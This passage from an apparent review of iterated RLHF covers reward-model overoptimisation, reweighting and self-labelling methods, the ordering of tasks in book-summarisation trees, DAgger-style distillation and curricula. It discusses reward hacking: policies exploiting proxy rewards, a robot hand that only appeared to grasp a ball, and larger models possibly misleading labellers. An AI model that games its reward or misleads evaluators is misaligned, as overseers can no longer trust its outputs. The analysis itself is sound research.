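| | All rounds concatenated | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model to optimise | Latest | About as good as the alternatives at 70 million parameters |
| | Mean or minimum score from all rounds' models | Close to concatenated data at 160 million parameters |
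| | One model with averaged parameters | Similar to the latest model |
| Starting point for the policy | Supervised model | Most robust |
| | Interpolated parameters | Improved each round but stayed behind |
| | Latest policy | Did not recover from overoptimisation |

Training on only the latest comparisons used 1,000 labels in every round, so a larger dataset cannot explain why the fourth round did so much better than the first. This is good evidence that labels on current outputs are more useful than the same number of labels on the supervised model's outputs.

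Concatenation, by contrast, used 4,000 labels in the fourth round. The fixed-size sample also drew on all four rounds but did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so most of concatenation's advantage probably came from the number of comparisons rather than their variety. Ensuring that every instruction appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

The small amount of data in the first round may also exaggerate the benefit of iteration here. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That threshold may not apply to different models and data, but a first round with 1,000 comparisons could have been unusually weak. A single round with 4,000 comparisons, all on the supervised model's responses, would be a useful control because it would use as many labels as the four rounds, but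 the paper doesn't report one.

Combining old proxy reward models gave no clear benefit when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or minimum of their scores did almost as well as concatenating the data by the fourth round. However, averaging the scores requires running every old model on every new response.

The choice of starting policy for each round mattered because an overoptimised policy was hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest policy, the divergence accumulated and the responses lost variety. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wu and colleagues also found that their book-summarisation policy lost variety when they continued from the previous round's policy.

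Interpolation sets each parameter somewhere between its values at the start and end of the previous round. It helped on average, but did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most. Restarting from the supervised model discards the policy's progress but keeps what the reward model learned from the labels, which can guide a new policy. The disadvantage is that the policy has to relearn the same behaviour in each round.

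Returns diminished after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions grew further apart at high KL divergence, and they did so fastest in the first round. Iteration therefore reduced the error, but the policy still moved away from its newest labels.

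These results do not directly test the estimate of β_RL · d · log k, because that formula applies when each round continues from the previous one, and the most successful runs restarted from the supervised model each round.

### What such small models can tell us

A policy with 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Wolf and colleagues justify its size partly by citing Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes, but that comparison covered only one round of training and used models much smaller than current ones.

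In the study, the value of combining reward models changed when the proxies grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, and interpolating policies worked better with the larger proxies. The results may not extrapolate precisely to large models, so poor performance with the smallest proxies is not a good reason to reject either method.

The broader findings are more likely to carry over because their explanations don't depend on size. Fresh comparisons cover responses that the old ones lacked, larger datasets constrain the reward model more tightly, and a policy with less varied responses gives reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reward. How much each effect matters could still differ greatly. Developers who use a stronger penalty or stop training earlier may not produce a policy as damaged as those in the study, in which case continuing from the latest policy would be less risky.

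Simulated labels also make the task easier because the gold model applies the same standard in every round, while human labellers disagree and may change their minds. Larger policies could also become better at writing answers that mislead people. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Collecting more labels from people who are fooled in the same way would not correct the reward, even if the labels covered every current response.

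### Reweighting old comparisons

Fresh human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Off-policy corrected reward modelling*, proposed by Ackermann and colleagues, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons instead. It applies the same importance weights that a developer can use to estimate the reward model's current accuracy from old test pairs.

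In theory, with enough data, this gives the reward model that best fits human preferences on the current policy's responses. The researchers demonstrated the method on a toy problem in which each action was a point on a plane. The reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and reweighting the original comparisons restored its accuracy near the policy's new position. After three iterations the policy was close to optimal, while ordinary training stagnated.

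They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the proxy, made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value function (the network that estimates expected reward). Over three seeds, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary proximal policy optimisation and 73.6% with three stages of the new method.

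A separate set of single runs suggests that the reweighting caused only part of this improvement:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary proximal policy optimisation | 59.6% |
| With the value function reset | 60.0% |
| With a new KL reference but the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone gave 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage method. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the standard deviation between seeds, which was two to three points in the main experiment.

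The actual weights make a small effect plausible. Raw probability ratios for whole responses vary enormously, so the researchers capped each ratio at 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001. This limits every pair's weight to at most about 1.002, and a pair that has become a trillion times less likely still has a weight of 0.97. Pairs of long responses can lose more weight, but the method is much closer to ordinary retraining in practice than in theory.

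The runs with a new KL reference also seem to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' results, in which policies continued from round to round failed. The strength of the KL penalty may explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for this model, 500 times as large as in Wolf and colleagues' study, so their policy had probably degraded less by the time the reference changed. This explanation needs a direct test because the two studies also used different tasks and models.

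### Why reweighting needs coverage

Reweighting can only change how much an existing comparison counts. Suppose the reference policy writes some type of response once in a million times, and the developer has 10,000 labelled pairs. There is a 98% chance that none of the 20,000 responses in those pairs is of that type. If none is, and the policy later writes that type half the time, the developer cannot learn whether people like it by reweighting the pairs.

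The theory requires the old policy to give a positive probability to every response the new policy might write. Language models meet this condition in principle, because their output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. In practice, a finite dataset can still contain no examples of a kind of response that the old policy rarely wrote and the new policy often writes. If it contains one, that comparison gets a very large weight, and the reward model's scores for half the new policy's responses may depend on a single labeller's choice.

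Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound that shows the cost. Let W be the largest weight, C the largest possible loss on one pair, and N the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted reward model's expected loss on current responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4 · W · 𝓡 + W · C · √(2 · log(2/δ) / N)

where 𝓡 measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as N grows. If a type of response goes from 1% to 50%, a pair of such responses has a weight of 50 × 50, or 2,500. Keeping the second term as small as it would be with W = 1 would take 2,500² times as many comparisons, or about 6 million times as many. This is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller.

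The developer also needs to know how probable each response was under the policy that generated it, which may be impossible to determine for comparisons from mixed or unknown sources.

### Separating new responses without judging them

Another approach uses the policy's new responses without human labels. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train the reward model both to preserve the choices in the original human comparisons and to distinguish more sharply between responses from the shifted policy. *Meta-learning* here means using one training objective to guide how the model learns from another.

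*MetaRM* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, explains how this affects the old comparisons. Each labelled pair pushes the reward model's parameters in some direction. The pair influences training more if that direction would also spread out the scores of the new responses, and less if it conflicts with the direction that would.

The spread of the scores therefore replaces human judgement of the new responses. This could help when the reward model gives them nearly identical scores and the old comparisons contain a feature that distinguishes good responses from bad ones. But if the reward model already scores five-caveat answers too highly, increasing their lead from 2 points to 3 would satisfy the new objective and make the error worse. The objective also pushes apart the scores of equally good responses, which should be equal.

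The old human labels protect against such errors only where they contain relevant evidence. Dou and colleagues report that the method repeatedly improved the policy, and the earlier paper used human judges and GPT-4 to compare the policy from several rounds with the supervised model. Those results support the method as a whole, but average quality could improve while some rare responses still receive inflated scores.

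### Using the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, gives the reward model more information about the current policy by feeding it the policy's hidden states along with the text of the response. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation. Only this component and the final scoring layer change during reinforcement learning, so frequent updates take little compute.

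The updates still need labels because the hidden states do not indicate which response people prefer. From several responses to a prompt, R2M labels the one with the highest reward score as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. A second term in the loss widens the differences between the responses' scores.

The original reward model was 72.3% accurate on a test set of preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI models. Adding the hidden states without further training reduced accuracy to between 68% and 69%, and training with R2M raised it to between 77% and 79%, depending on the policy. In the summarisation experiment, the policy's win rate was 81.6% with R2M, compared with 75.3% for an otherwise similar reinforcement learning method.

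The hidden states seem to matter. Updating only the scoring layer, using the reward model's own rankings, lowered the summarisation win rate to 66.9%. In a chat experiment, replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the length-corrected win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% for the unchanged reward model.

However, the labels can turn an existing mistake into training data. If the reward model overrates answers with five caveats, it is likely to label one of them the winner and an ordinary answer the loser. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors in the scores cancel out on average when the term that widens differences is applied to them. A preference for caveats is a systematic error, so it doesn't cancel out. The higher accuracy on UltraFeedback cannot rule out this problem, because the test measured preferences in a fixed dataset rather than between the trained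 policy's latest responses.

### Letting the reward model label its own data

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) proposes a self-supervised method called SAVE. It adds a component to the reward model to estimate the average reward of the policy's responses to each prompt. Responses that score above this estimate count as good and those below it as bad. SAVE then updates the reward model to push the scores of good responses further above the estimate and those of bad responses further below it. At first it ignores responses that score close to the estimate, then gradually includes them as training continues.

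SAVE replaces the human label with a comparison between the reward model's own score and its estimate of the average. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt have five caveats and score 2, while the rest are ordinary answers that score 0. The estimated average is 1, so SAVE labels every five-caveat answer good and every ordinary answer bad. If people prefer the ordinary answers, each update strengthens the reward model's mistake.

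Wang and colleagues argue that training the policy helps because it produces responses on which the reward model makes larger errors. Their experiments support part of this argument. SAVE raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% when the policy was trained and to 76.5% when it was frozen. But finding responses that the reward model misjudges does not provide the correct labels for them.

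The gain was also modest compared with a simpler alternative, further training on an existing preference dataset, which reached 76.4% accuracy. The results depended heavily on how the reward model labelled its data. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, without R2M's hidden states, gave at most 76.1%. The researchers explain that this method forces a gap even between two equally good answers. Using the group's mean score instead of the learned estimate reduced accuracy to about 69%.

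The improved reward model helped train a better policy. A new Qwen3-4B policy trained against it had a length-corrected win rate of 54.2% on a chat benchmark, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained against the original reward model. An AI model judged the responses, and the researchers acknowledge that human preference studies would be stronger evidence. Their policies had 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the method behaves with much larger models.

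A reward model can improve by training on its own labels if most of them are right and the training helps it apply the same judgement more consistently. But its own labels add no new information about what people want, so they can't reveal a systematic mistake. Even 50 human labels on pairs of answers, one with five caveats and one ordinary, could reveal a mistake as large as the one in the example.

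## In what order to train shallow and deep tasks

Fresh labels help only while the policy's inputs resemble those the labellers saw. In a tree of tasks, how long the inputs stay similar depends partly on the order in which the developer trains the policy on tasks at different heights.

### Starting at the bottom of the tree

Training changes the leaf summaries, so labels already collected higher in the tree go out of date. If a developer collects 1,000 comparisons at each of four heights and then trains on all 4,000, the 3,000 from above the leaves will be based on inputs the policy no longer produces. A developer who trains the leaves first can collect those 3,000 comparisons afterwards, on inputs closer to the final ones. The later comparisons should also be more reliable, because labellers disagree more when the summaries they see are incoherent.

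For these reasons, and to save labellers' time, Wu and colleagues trained their book-summarisation model in three stages:

1. In the first-leaves stage, labellers worked only on the 10 to 13 leaves at the start of each book.
2. In the first-subtree stage, they also worked on the single height-1 task above those leaves. The researchers collected these labels separately, so they could vary the mix of the two heights in training.
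3. In the full-tree stage, a program picked a level of the tree at random and then a random task at that level.

The last rule spread labels roughly evenly over the levels. An average book has about 200 leaves but only one final summary, so the final summary was about 200 times as likely to be picked as any particular leaf.

The researchers had no formal rule for when to add the next task. They added the height-1 task once the leaf summaries looked reasonable, and moved to the full tree when they judged the model "good enough". In hindsight, they would have started with something easier. Reward modelling worked less well on their leaves than it had on Reddit posts, and they thought shorter passages would have shown progress much sooner.

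### Two heights did about as well as the whole tree

The full-tree stage added little. When labellers who had read the books rated complete summaries, the model trained only on first subtrees did about as well as the one trained on full trees. Automatic tests gave a similar result for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Test | First subtree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| BookSum, ROUGE-1 | 43.19 | 41.51 |
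| BookSum, ROUGE-L | 17.10 | 16.88 |
| BookSum, BERTScore | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 21.55 | 21.03 |

BookSum compares a model's summaries with reference summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-L counts words shared in the same order, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meaning. In the NarrativeQA test, another model answered questions about a book using only the summaries, and ROUGE-L compared its answers with the correct ones.

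These differences are small. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on full trees scored 36.79 on ROUGE-1, so model size mattered far more than the last stage of training. The BERTScore difference is about a tenth of the typical variation between books. Both tests also used the joined summaries from one level below the top, so only the human ratings tested the final merging task.

More full-tree training then made the last 175-billion-parameter model noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had seen this in ratings of individual tasks before the final evaluation, and they used the earlier model for the tests in the table.

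Wu and colleagues considered several explanations. They had done little tuning of the largest models' training settings because of the cost. The higher tasks had poorer inputs and noisier labels. The mix of tasks in reinforcement learning may also have been wrong, because only about a third were leaves, compared with about 90% in a real tree. The best full-tree model was in fact worse than the best first-subtree model at the lower heights and better at the higher ones, and the two had similar results on whole books.

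That trade-off does not fit the last model, which received worse ratings at *every* height. The researchers acknowledged that it may have been better at the higher tasks and only looked worse because its lower summaries had changed. They also suspected the supervised model or the reward model, but on the lower tasks neither was much worse than its counterpart trained on first-subtree data. The reward model may still have generalised worse during reinforcement learning, which a test on old data could easily miss. The researchers also could not rule out a bug or random variation between runs, and wrote that they had no good hypothesis for why additional full-tree data had lowered performance.

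The comparison still suggests that severe input shift is unlikely at these heights. The first-subtree model had never trained on a task above height 1 or on anything beyond the opening of a book. If unfamiliar inputs had severely hurt performance on the higher tasks, this model should have been affected most, and full-tree training should have given a clear advantage.

A moderate shift remains possible. The full-tree stage took many of its inputs from trees that older models had written, so it could remove only part of the mismatch. Its losses on the leaves may also have cancelled out its gains on the higher tasks. The lesson for a developer with a similar task is to train the lowest two heights and test the whole tree before paying for labels near the top.

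### Training on the inputs the current model produces

Ross and Bagnell's *forward training* is the strictest version of the bottom-up order. It trains a separate policy for each step of a task, starting with the first. Each later policy learns from the situations that the finished policies before it produce, so every policy trains on the inputs it will later receive. Ross and colleagues call the method impractical for long tasks, because a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies.

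A book tree would need only about four policies, one for each height, but Wu and colleagues got better results from a single model. Separate models would also leave some input shift at each height, because each policy would read its own summaries of earlier parts of the book as context.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, keeps a single policy and repeatedly updates its training data:

1. An expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions.
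2. The policy performs the task itself, and the developer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the right action.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the old ones and retrains the policy on the combined data.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the developer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In step 2, the expert may also take over for randomly chosen actions, less often in each round. This stops a weak early policy from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach.

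The policy learns from the expert's labels how to recover from its own mistakes. In Ross and colleagues' Super Mario example, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a policy that imitated recordings of the expert often got stuck against one. Under DAgger, the policy received labels for those situations and learned to get out of them.

The guarantee for DAgger is

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

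where T and u have the same meaning as before (the number of steps and the most that one mistake can add), and ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and u equal to 3, the middle term is 3. The quadratic bound for plain imitation, T²ε, would be 100 at the same error rate.

The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is generally not true of neural networks. The guarantee is therefore a reason to try the method on language models, but it doesn't establish that the method will work on them.

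How much DAgger helps depends on how much of the input comes from the policy. In a handwriting test, the model read a word one letter at a time and used its guess for the previous letter as a clue. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues note that the model's guess was only a small part of its input. In a book tree, by contrast, the model wrote all the text that the higher tasks summarise.

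The main drawback is how much of the expert's time this takes. In a racing game, DAgger used about 1,000 labels per round for 20 rounds, or about 20,000 in total, and a person could provide five steering labels a second. In the book study, each written summary took 10 to 15 minutes, so 20,000 summaries would take more than 3,300 hours even at 10 minutes each.

The labelling loop in the book study already resembled DAgger, since the researchers usually took inputs from their best current model and trained on all past data. But most of their later labels were comparisons. If both summaries in a pair repeat the same mistake, the policy cannot learn how to avoid it from the comparison, but it can learn this from a summary written by a person.

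### Corrections from a stronger model

Recent work on language-model agents reduces the cost by using a stronger model as the expert. In *on-policy distillation*, the model in training (the student) attempts a task by itself. The stronger model (the teacher) then gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

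Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared this with a form of DAgger on software repair. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of turns falls during training. Whoever acts, the student learns from what the teacher would have done. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The scores are the percentages of real software issues resolved on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

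| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating successful teacher attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. On-policy distillation also started slowly. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student resolved 13% of a 100-task subset, compared with 20% under DAgger. The researchers attribute this to a weak student soon going wrong when it works alone, which leaves the teacher giving feedback on attempts that are already failing. Their reasoning resembles the argument for delaying the higher tasks until the leaf summaries are readable.

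Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's next-token probabilities differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise suggests that imitation led the student into situations that the teacher's recordings did not cover.

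In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had the student begin each task, then switched to the expert at a random point within the first 30 turns. They kept only attempts whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 corrected attempts and 961 ordinary expert attempts resolved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified, 4.6 points more than one trained on about 2,000 ordinary expert attempts. The two training sets were nearly the same size, so the corrections probably caused the gain.

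The student's own text helped as input but not as a target for imitation. When the researchers also trained the 32-billion-parameter student on its own turns, it scored 31.8%, compared with 40.0% in the best run. This was almost the same as its score before the additional training. A 7-billion-parameter student showed no such drop. In some of the successful attempts, an agent had read the same files over and over. Leaving these attempts in lowered the larger student's score to 36.4%, although they made up less than 4% of the data.

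*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) is an early example of training a model in two stages to correct its own mistakes. The model answers a question, then makes a second attempt with its first answer in view. The first stage trains the second attempt while a KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the starting model. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. Unlike the book study, which began with the lower task, this method can begin with the deeper one, the second attempt, because the penalty keeps its inputs, the first answers, nearly fixed while the model learns it.

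### Making tasks longer in steps

Several reinforcement learning methods start with short tasks and lengthen them during training. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built long problems by chaining primary-school mathematics questions, so that each answer supplied a number for the next question. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on single questions, then 200 steps on chains of two, and so on up to five. The model earned a reward only if its last answer was correct:

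| Questions in the chain | Before training | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% |

(The figure for chains of three comes from the model that had trained on chains of up to three.)

The controls show that the order mattered. Training only on single questions raised accuracy on chains of two to just 39.4%. Training only on chains of five did not improve performance on long chains, and neither did training on a random mixture of all five lengths with the same compute.

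Training on one length also prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to four, its accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.2%. The higher accuracy helps because the algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same question, and learns nothing if all of them fail. If the model gave eight answers per question and every question were equally hard, the chance of at least one success would rise from 25% to 54%.

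Motwani and colleagues also argue that solving long chains requires skills beyond accuracy on single questions. The untrained model answered 82.8% of single questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but they measured only 35.1%. Part of this gap may arise because chaining also changes the numbers in the later questions, which can make them harder or less natural.

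*AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes a similar method, ScalingInter-RL, which gradually raises the number of turns an agent may take. On a search task, performance improved quickly and then collapsed when training used a limit of 10 turns from the start. With a limit of five, training was stable but performance stopped improving. The gradual schedule avoided both problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 38.25% of the search questions, compared with 34% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

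On WebArena, a test of using websites, the model trained with the schedule scored 26% and the one trained without it scored 22%. These scores are consistent with a test of only 50 tasks, which would mean the models differ by two tasks. But the paper's text gives the second score as 16%. The search result is therefore better evidence, though still modest.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Elastic Horizon* that success levels off beyond a certain number of turns, while the compute required keeps growing. Their method adjusts the turn limit using the 90th percentile of the lengths of successful attempts. If nine in ten successes took at most 18 turns, for example, the method would aim for a limit near 18. On two agent benchmarks, it had the highest success rates of the methods compared and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

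### What carries over to human labels

These curricula mostly solve the problem that a model rewarded only at the end of a long chain rarely succeeds at first, so it has little to learn from. The book study did not have this problem, because Wu and colleagues gave every summary its own reward, and even when two final summaries are both poor, one can still be preferred. We should therefore expect a smaller benefit from ordering the heights than *h1* reports for its chains. The benefit could be larger for a developer who rewards only the finished summary.

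Automatic rewards also stay correct when the task gets longer. An answer key for a chain of five questions is as reliable as one for a single question, but a reward model trained on leaf comparisons may score a height-2 summary inaccurately. With human feedback, each new stage therefore needs new comparisons for the reward model as well as new tasks for the policy.

A developer could still use a measured rule to decide when to move on to deeper tasks. For example, they could have two labellers judge a sample of height-1 pairs, and collect more labels at that height only if the two agree nearly as often as they do on leaves. This would replace the informal "good enough" with a check on whether the next labels are worth buying.

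People could also supply expert corrections, as Lauffer and colleagues suggest. In the book study, writing one summary took about as long as making three comparisons. On the first leaves, 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries, but 10,000 of each worked much better than 20,000 written summaries. This suggests writing summaries at the start of a stage and switching to comparisons once the policy is competent.

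### Dividing 10,000 labels between the heights

The best division of labels depends on where errors arise. A statement in the final summary of an average book passes through one task at each of four heights, so the error rates at the four heights roughly add up, however many tasks each height contains. Suppose the error rate at height h is

c_h / √n_h

where n_h is the number of labels at that height and c_h is the difficulty of the task there. With c_h at 1, 100 labels leave an error rate of 10% and 10,000 leave 1%. The total is lowest when n_h is proportional to c_h^(2/3), because an additional label then reduces the error equally at every height.

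Now compare two assumptions. In the first, most errors arise when the model reads the book, so c is 8 for leaves and 1 everywhere else. In the second, input shift makes each height twice as hard as the one below, so c is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rounded to the nearest ten, the best divisions are:

| Height | Errors mostly at the leaves | Errors growing with height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,710 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,430 | 1,740 |
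| 2 | 1,430 | 2,770 |
| 3 | 1,430 | 4,390 |

A developer who does not know which assumption is right can check what a wrong guess would cost. These are the total error rates:

| Division of labels | If errors are mostly at the leaves | If errors grow with height |
|---|---|---|
| Best for errors at the leaves | 19% | 38% |
| Best for errors growing with height | 30% | 27% |
| 2,500 at each height | 22% | 30% |

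A wrong guess adds about 11 percentage points, while an even split adds only about three in either case. The even split is also close to what random selection by level produced in the book study's last stage.

Better still, the developer could begin with 1,000 labels at each height, working upwards from the leaves. Both divisions include at least that many at every height, so none of these labels would be wasted under either plan. Ratings at each height, checked against the book, would then show where the other 6,000 labels are needed. If most errors arise at the leaves, the developer should collect the additional leaf labels first, because training on them will change the inputs to every height above.

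Labels near the top also require many more books than leaf labels do. With three comparisons per task, 4,390 labels at height 3 would require about 1,460 books, and the model would first have to write more than 300,000 lower-level summaries. The 1,100 leaf labels could come from two books, although a wider selection would be better.

The calculation treats each height as a separate skill, which probably overstates the need for labels at the top. The first-subtree model had no labels above height 1 and still summarised whole books about as well as the full-tree model, so some of what it learned on the lower tasks must have carried over to the higher ones.
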